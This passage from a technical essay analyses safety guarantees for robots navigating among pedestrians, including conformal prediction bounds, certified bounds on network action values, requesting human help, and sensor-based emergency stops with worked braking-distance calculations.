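where $\delta$ is the target chosen by the designer, $B_t$ is 1 if the robot failed to track a relevant pedestrian, and $N_t$ is 1 if no available action passed the check. The formula is unusually open about its exceptions. An undetected pedestrian doesn't violate the guarantee, because the bound simply rises by the same amount.

The remaining term, $r_T$, shrinks to zero slowly. For large $T$ it is close to $\pi C / (2\ln T)$, where $C$ is a constant in the controller. If $C = 1$, the term is 0.17 after 10,000 steps and 0.11 after a million. A smaller $C$ tightens the bound, but it also makes the controller require an infinite margin sooner after a run of misses. No action can pass the check when the margin is infinite, so $N_t$ increases.

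The more basic problem is that the bound is an average over all trips, most of which are ordinary. In the earlier example, one trip in 1,000 was novel. With $\delta$ at 1 per cent and every other term at zero, the robot could be too close to someone on every step of every novel trip and still reach only a tenth of what the bound allows. A designer who needs protection in novel situations would have to measure those separately, which requires knowing which situations are novel.

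People also react to the robot. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a new plan changes how pedestrians move, so margins fixed beforehand lose their guarantee. It also criticizes adaptive margins for needing a long warm-up period. It instead simulates how people would respond to each new plan and calculates the margins from that. The guarantee then depends on the simulated people. If they step aside and real people don't, the MIT robot's problem recurs in another part of the system.

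### Certified bounds on action values

The certified bounds of Lütjens and colleagues rest on a different assumption: the robot may misjudge its surroundings, but only by a known amount. Suppose it measures a gap of 2 metres to a pedestrian and the measurement could be off by 0.3 metres. The network's values for two movements depend on the gap as follows:

| Movement | Value at 2.0 m | Lowest value between 1.7 and 2.3 m |
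|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Wide pass | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A robot that trusts its measurement takes the close pass, while one that compares the lowest values takes the wide pass.

Finding a large network's exact minimum output is hard, so the method computes a lower bound by passing a range of values through the network layer by layer. Many units output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged. If a unit's input range includes both, the method encloses its output between two straight lines. This bound may be lower than the network's true minimum but never higher.

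A follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports fewer collisions when observations are noisy or deliberately falsified, and also demonstrates the method with adversaries that change their behaviour. The certificate still covers only errors in the observations. If the pedestrian walks straight on and the correct value of a close pass is −10, the bound of 0.8 on the network's output remains valid. A larger allowance for measurement error would make the robot keep further from everyone, which might prevent a collision without detecting the unusual behaviour.

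### Asking a person

A human supervisor may know what to do in a situation that is new to the policy, but the robot first has to request help. At the rates in the delivery example, the robot would make 5,075 requests, 80 of them on novel trips. If each request took two minutes, a supervisor would spend 169 hours on them. The same number of requests made at random would cover only about five of the 100 novel trips. Random requests did better than uncertainty in CoinRun because the uncertainty signals there had barely responded to the change.

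A robot could instead ask for help whenever its situation differs by more than a set amount from every situation a supervisor has already demonstrated. This rule doesn't use the network's confidence, but it is safe only if situations that look similar to the robot call for similar actions. Black ice can look like dry asphalt but requires different driving. The supervisor must also be available and answer quickly enough. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 5 metres during a five-second wait, so it needs a safe way to stop until the answer arrives.

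### Limits that don't depend on the network

A separate distance sensor that stops the robot whenever something comes too close doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, but its designer has to choose the trigger distance from physical assumptions. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, needs 0.1 seconds to react, and can brake at 1 m/s². It travels 0.6 metres in the 1.1 seconds it takes to stop. A pedestrian who keeps walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.54 metres in that time, so the trigger distance must be at least 2.14 metres.

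A fixed limit severely restricts a robot's movement in a crowd. At the density in Yao and colleagues' simulation, a circle with a radius of 2.14 metres contains two people on average, so the robot would hardly ever move. At 0.25 m/s, the top speed of Rana and colleagues' office robot, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.55 metres, and the circle would usually be empty. So a fixed limit is easiest to use on a slow robot.

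Such a stop doesn't depend on the policy's network, but it may use the same sensors. Yao and colleagues' robot finds people with a laser scanner, and they list missed people and sensitivity to lighting among its weaknesses. If the emergency stop used the same scanner, it could miss the same person at the same time. A bumper or a second type of sensor would fail in different ways. Some dangers also can't be measured as a distance. A force limit could stop SEVI's arm when it presses too hard on a connector, but it wouldn't detect that a stack of blocks is about to fall.

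The limit itself can be wrong in a novel scenario. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 2.1 seconds and 1.1 metres to stop. The pedestrian covers 2.94 metres in that time, so the safe distance rises from 2.14 to 4.04 metres. The sensor would work as designed but stop the robot too late. The robot could detect the change with a short braking test at the start of each trip, or with a detector that compares expected and actual deceleration. It could then slow down until the original limit is sufficient again.
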